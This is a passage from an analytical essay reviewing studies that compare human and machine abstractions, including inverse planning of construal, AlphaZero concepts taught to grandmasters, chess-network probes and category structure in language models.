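The hardest case in the notch study had this structure, since the walker could reach her preferred goal in one grid without using the notches. A program that accounted for both her preference and her construal identified her preference correctly, as did most participants. Across all four cases, people's judgements of preference correlated 0.97 with this program's output and 0.76 with the output of a program that assumed every walker knew about the notches. Four cases are too few for the correlations to mean much. The hardest case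 is more informative because it was the only one where the two programs inferred different preferences.

The participants could judge a walker's construal without first knowing her preference, so a purpose and a construal can each help to reveal the other. But if an observer knows nothing about either, many combinations of the two may explain the same behaviour equally well.

Rane and colleagues suggest that the same mistake could affect many AI systems that try to learn what people value. Someone who doesn't apply for government aid may not know she is eligible, but a system that assumes she knows will infer that she doesn't want the money.

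### Estimating what a driver ignores

Banerjee and colleagues consider a related problem, in which the observer knows what a driver wants but not what she tends to overlook. They call it attention-aware inverse planning. The driver's habits of attention are a set of weights, λ, where a negative weight for ice, for example, means that she tends to leave ice out of her construal. The observer looks for the weights that make her driving most probable:

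P(path | λ) = Σ P(path | c) × P(c | λ)

The sum runs over all the construals the driver might have chosen at the start. For each one, the observer multiplies the probability that someone with her habits would choose it by the probability of her path under it. The observer never has to decide which construal she used on a particular trip.

The researchers first tested the method on a simple grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They created 1,000 simulated drivers with different habits of attention, generated 125 trips for each, and tried to recover the habits from the trips. The method worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that value-guided construal makes a driver attend to it almost regardless of her habits, so an observer can learn little from her driving about whether she would otherwise ignore parked cars.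 The same may be true whenever the stakes are high enough to override someone's habits of attention.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked whether an observer could explain a driver's behavior without construals, by inventing a suitable reward. A driver who keeps crossing ice might not notice it, or she might enjoy it. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, and gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning method the true rewards. The method could then add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust its estimates of how random and how far-sighted the driver was.

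Even with this freedom, it couldn't reproduce her behaviour. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often. The best imitation mostly crossed the first patch, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The result shows that a strange reward can't always make up for a missing detail, but it doesn't indicate how often the standard method would fail, because the researchers chose this scene to show that it can.

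For a more realistic test, they used GPUDrive, a driving simulator, with ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. In many scenes, the driver had to give way, merge onto a highway or change lanes. A program trained to drive in the simulator controlled one car, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. On each trip, the program could see only one other vehicle, chosen partly by its usefulness and partly by the simulated driver's habits, which concerned how other vehicles were moving relative to the driver's car.

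Which vehicle a program saw could matter a great deal. In one highway scene, a program that saw only the car ahead drove around it, much as it did when it could see all the traffic. When it saw only a car behind it, it drove straight towards its goal and crashed. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different habits and generated 80 trips, or about 12 minutes of driving, for each. Their method could reliably estimate the drivers' habits from these trips.

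All the driving came from programs built on the same model that the researchers used to interpret it. The tests therefore show that an observer with the right model can detect the habits from behaviour. They don't show that people have such habits or that the method would find them, and the researchers list tests on human drivers as a next step. The researchers also gave the method the correct reward and a short list of possible habits. Rane and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about the reward, but their observer had only two preferences and two construals to consider. Neither study tested whether an observer could discover a possibility missing from its list.

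### What all these people already share

The tree experts and the fishers all have human senses and bodies, and most of them share a good deal of culture. The studies never removed these similarities, so they don't show that a difference in purpose would be the only barrier between people and a machine.

The walkers in the notch study were programs, although participants knew them by names such as Janet, so participants had in a sense inferred a machine's construal. But people had designed that construal, using blocks and notches that any participant could see. A program that learned its own elements might respond to a combination of pixels that has no name and doesn't look like an object.

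Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, point out that people need comparable concepts to avoid misunderstanding each other. If one person's idea of a cell phone matches another's idea of a flashlight, a request to make a call will be misunderstood. The tree experts' concepts were comparable in this sense, because they could all identify the oak they disagreed about.

Human categories can match those of an animal with very different senses by luck. Medin and colleagues note that woodticks have a category that corresponds closely to the human concept of a mammal, but ticks recognise its members by the presence of butyric acid rather than by their appearance or whether they bear live young. People can predict which animals a tick will treat alike because the acid happens to mark a group they already know. If the acid occurred in a scattered mixture of mammals, birds and lizards, someone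 who knew that the tick was looking for blood would understand its purpose but would still need a chemical test to classify a new animal.

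## Comparisons of human and machine representations

Grandmasters and chess programs both play to win, so researchers can use chess to compare players that have roughly the same goal but differ in memory, search and experience. Studies of video games, pictures and words hold other things constant, such as what people and machines see or what a network learns from.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

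*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chess experts can learn the ideas behind AlphaZero's surprising moves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

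Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a pattern in the network's activations, the numbers that a layer produces for a position. They began with positions in which the search ranked one line of play above another. They then looked for a set of weights, mostly zeros, that gives the higher-ranked line a higher weighted total of activations at every step, or a lower total if the point of the plan is to prevent something. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 3, 1 and 2 in the higher-ranked line and 1, 1 and 4 in the other. A weight of 1 on the first activation and 0 on the others would work, because the totals would be 3 and 1. The layers they used have 16,384 activations, and the weights had to work against several lower-ranked lines at once. Other positions in which the same weights separate good play from bad can then serve as puzzles that illustrate the concept.

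This procedure produces many patterns that are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another program could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. The researchers trained it to copy the finished program on some puzzles and tested it on others. Students learned a concept faster from its own puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

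The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. That removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. Because the test considers only what appears in games, a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could count as new.

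Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four of the remaining concepts. They tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
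|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. Four moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

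In practice, this is close to the working definition of "alien". The grandmasters knew the purpose, saw examples and had to apply what they had learned to new cases, so the concepts they learned were unfamiliar rather than alien. The other five may be alien, but four examples are few, and a single hard puzzle could hide an improvement.

The evidence for learning is also incomplete, because the researchers compared their machine students with others trained on random positions but had no such comparison for the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising continuations, a grandmaster might simply look harder for quiet moves and sacrifices. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think top players are less likely to be affected because they already search for non-obvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

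### What the filters hide

The first filter kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which makes it impossible to estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. A grandmaster might well fail to learn the concepts that the weaker version couldn't, but the researchers never tested this. They removed 97.6% of the concepts, but that figure isn't an estimate of how many are alien to people, because many of those removed may have been familiar, useless or limited to a single position. The method also finds only concepts that a weighted sum can express, so it would miss any that the network stores in a more complicated form.

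A difference in purpose doesn't easily explain why the surviving concepts were new to the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in experience, which falls under data in the list of rival explanations given earlier. People learn early which ideas matter in which positions, such as developing pieces towards the centre and not trading a queen for lesser pieces. AlphaZero formed its own associations between positions and ideas, and sometimes applies a familiar idea where a human player wouldn't consider it.

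Capacity probably matters as well. The queen sacrifice works only because of one pawn, and a player has to calculate several moves ahead to confirm it. One grandmaster called an idea hard to spot even after seeing the solution. A player could understand the principle of such a sacrifice and still be unable to tell, in a timed game, whether it works.

Human and machine purposes may also differ in detail. AlphaZero learned to get the best result against a copy of itself, whereas a grandmaster has to beat a human opponent who gets tired and makes mistakes. She may reasonably prefer an advantage she knows how to handle to a slightly larger one that requires perfect play. So although both play to win, they may value some positions differently.

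### Human concepts inside chess networks

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the network's activations, even though nothing in its training encouraged human-like play. Many became predictable around the time the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. Playing by the same rules and with the same aim as humans seems to have been enough to produce them. However, predicting a concept from the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose moves.

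In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a chess program that plays at grandmaster level without search. The program is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained simple detectors to recognise six human concepts from the activations in each layer, including the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns can't easily chase a knight away. In the early layers, the best detectors were right about 80 to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, most scored between 50% and 65%, when guessing would score about 50%. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers move towards alien representations.

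That conclusion goes further than the evidence. All 18 layers belong to one network with one objective and one training history, so differences in purpose or data cannot explain why the detectors do worse in the later layers. A likelier reason is that the later layers have to select a move. Once the network has used the information about a knight outpost, it may not need to keep that information in a form that a simple detector can find. The most elaborate detector, which used all of a layer's activations, did worse than the two simpler ones, which suggests that the low scores partly reflect the detectors or the small number of labelled positions. Also, no one tried to teach people what the later layers represent.

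The researchers also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. The aim and the rules of movement stay the same, but memorized openings don't help. Detectors trained on ordinary chess lost between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the method, which is less than the "10-20%" in the paper's summary. The network's play declined more, from grandmaster strength to nearer amateur level. The training data are the best explanation, since the network had learned from games with the usual starting position.

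### People and networks at the same video game

A network that plays a video game can have the same screen, buttons and score as a person. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* compares people who played arcade games in a brain scanner with three deep Q-networks, which learn action values like those in the corridor example. Researchers can test for similarity by measuring how well a weighted combination of a network's activations predicts activity in each part of the brain. The study found similarities between the networks' features and the brain's, including some in the order of processing.

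The result fits the idea that people and machines with the same task form similar representations. But the players and the networks shared both a purpose and the picture on the screen, so the result can't show which of these matters. Predicting brain activity well also doesn't rule out that a network has many features no person has, because a weighted combination can use the features that match the brain and ignore the rest.

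Networks can also resemble people without having the same objective. In *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models*, each network learned to copy the button presses of one person playing a complex video game, rather than to beat the game. Its activations then predicted that person's brain activity better than several controls, including the button presses themselves. The improvement was clearest in brain areas concerned with movement, touch and vision.

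*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes a similar result for Centaur, a language model that learned to predict people's behaviour. The researchers used brain scans from 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a decision task. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than the activations of Llama, the general language model on which Centaur is based.

These results suggest that similar representations do not require a shared objective, since data about human behaviour seem able to produce some of the same resemblance. However, to predict what a person will do next, a network may have to represent her goal, though it could do so without having that goal itself.

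### Changing how a network sees

Image classifiers usually agree with people about ordinary photographs. But someone who knows how a classifier works can change a picture of an apple so slightly that people barely notice, and the classifier will confidently label it a toaster. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, this shows that the classifier's concept of an apple differed from ours even when both gave the same answer on natural images.

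According to the essay, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required the same answer for all of them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, an attacker had to add a dark outline and use the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, the attacker coloured it green and added spikes.

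The classifier had to name what was in the picture both before and after the change, so a new purpose is unlikely to explain why its mistakes became easier to understand. The essay attributes the improvement to the network's architecture. The change could equally count as one to the machine's senses, because the network now receives each image at several scales, as a person does when walking towards something. Requiring consistent answers also changes the training objective. The example doesn't separate the effects of architecture, senses and training objective. People also supplied the labels, so the classifiers already had human categories to learn from.

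### Birds and furniture in language models

Language models make it easier to compare objectives, because researchers have trained many of them in different ways on similar kinds of text. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with classic data on human categories. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 common categories, such as birds and furniture, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is. The models range from Word2Vec (2013) and BERT (2019) to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 (all 2024) and smaller relatives of DeepSeek-R1 (2025). The study had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it needed access to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent words. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

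Shani and colleagues clustered each model's vectors for the items and compared the clusters with the human categories, using a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average score was about 0.55 in each model's best layer. For the vectors a model starts with, before it takes context into account, they report an average of about 0.45. That figure is hard to reconcile with an appendix that lists only scores below 0.3 for these vectors. It is plausible that the models roughly recover human categories, but the exact level of agreement is uncertain.

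The models matched people's typicality ratings less well. The researchers ranked items by how close each one's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. The table gives the correlations for some of the models, using their starting vectors. The columns are named after the psychologists who collected the ratings.

| Model | Year | Rosch (1973) | Rosch (1975) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) |
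|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 2013 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 2019 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CLIP text encoder | 2021 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 2024 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 2024 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Model size clearly doesn't explain how close a model comes to people here. The CLIP text encoder has about 63 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the Llama model, and does better on all three sets. Its training to match captions with images may not explain this advantage, since Word2Vec learned only from text and does better than CLIP on two of the sets.

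Shani and colleagues think the training objective is the main reason for the advantage of encoders, the type of network BERT belongs to. BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, while models like Llama learned to predict the next word. To check that the data weren't responsible, the researchers compared GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5, four model families whose training data they could roughly match. The encoder advantage remained. However, T5 is the only one of the four with an encoder, and it differs from the others in architecture as well as objective.

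When the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models came closer to the human categories than smaller ones, although size made no such difference in English. The smaller models had probably seen too little text in the other four languages.

The comparison of typicality is also uneven because only the people answered a question. Someone who rates a penguin as a poor example of a bird can think about flight, feathers and the birds she has seen. The researchers gave the models only a neutral sentence such as "This is a penguin", or no sentence at all, and measured a distance between vectors. A model might store information about penguins elsewhere and use it when someone asks. The weak correlations show that this distance is a poor guide to human typicality, but not that the models can't judge it.

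### Compression without a goal

Shani and colleagues argue that language models and people also make different trade-offs between compression and meaning. They score a set of categories with the formula

L = I(X; C) + β × D

The first term, I(X; C), is the information, in bits, that an item's category provides about which item it is. The second, D, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. The researchers set β, the weight on this spread, to 1. A low score means few, compact categories. Putting every item into one category makes the first term 0 but the spread large, while giving each item its own category does the reverse.

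The score can penalize a category made for a goal. Suppose a model places four things on a line: a fleece at 0, an evening dress at 2, a paperback at 10 and an encyclopedia at 12. Grouping them as clothes and books costs 1 bit, and every item is 1 away from the centre of its category, so L = 1 + 1 = 2. A hiker packing for a week in the mountains would group the fleece with the paperback, as things to take, and the dress with the encyclopedia, as things to leave at home. This also costs 1 bit, but every item is 5 away from its centre, so L = 1 + 25 = 26. The hiker's grouping scores much worse because the formula doesn't include her goal.

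The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep extra detail that helps them reason flexibly. But part of the difference comes from the method. The researchers formed the models' clusters with k-means, which picks clusters to reduce the squared distances in D. People did not form categories such as "furniture" to be compact in a language model's vectors. With the same number of clusters, k-means should nearly always produce less spread than categories from another source, whatever the model.

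Barsalou's experiments give some reason to believe that human categories are inefficient because they serve many purposes, but the study didn't measure flexibility, and neither the people nor the models had a goal. Among 13 models, the researchers also found no reliable relation between the compression score and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It would be a mistake to treat the score as a measure of how well a person's or a model's abstractions serve any purpose.

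### A training objective is not a purpose

A training objective is the score that a training procedure uses to adjust a network, and it can differ from the system's purpose. For example, a network trained to predict the next word can later help someone plan a journey or correct a contract. Its training explains how it acquired its abstractions, but not what it is trying to do when it uses them, or whether it is trying to do anything.

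The comparison between BERT and Llama is therefore weak evidence about purpose. BERT is trained to fill in missing words and Llama to predict the next one, but these objectives don't give the models different purposes for representing birds. Any differences between their vectors would show the effect of objectives and architecture, not what would happen if a machine's purpose were unlike ours.

The agreement between language models and people is just as hard to interpret. A model trained on human text learns from writers who already group robins with sparrows and chairs with tables. It could pick up these categories whatever its objective was, and it might keep them even if further training gave it a very strange purpose. Language models may therefore make machine abstractions in general look more human than they are. AlphaZero is a better test because it was trained without human games,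 although people invented the pieces and the rules.

### When a request supplies the goal

People usually give a language model a goal, so the most direct comparison with ad hoc categories would look at what the goal changes. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) describe how a stated goal can lead to a result the user didn't intend. Someone asks a system to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. She has in mind bold shapes and very little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both versions serve the stated goal. If she had asked for a clearer poster, the layout would have mattered more, and dull colours might have been acceptable.

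Subramonyam and colleagues describe each interpretation as a frame, much like Barsalou's. The frame lists the features that seem relevant, the preferred value of each, the limits on how they can combine, and what the result should achieve. A mismatch can therefore come from different aims or from a missing detail, as with Alice and the unlocked doors. In the poster example, the system's frame might not have included the amount of text. The requester could correct that by saying a child should be able to understand the poster from across the room.

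The paper offers a framework for designing such exchanges but doesn't test how well they work. Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that the frame a system displays matches its internal state. A system could describe its interpretation in familiar terms, such as colour and typography, when something quite different determined the picture. The requester would have better grounds for trusting the description if she could use it to predict how the system would change the next poster.
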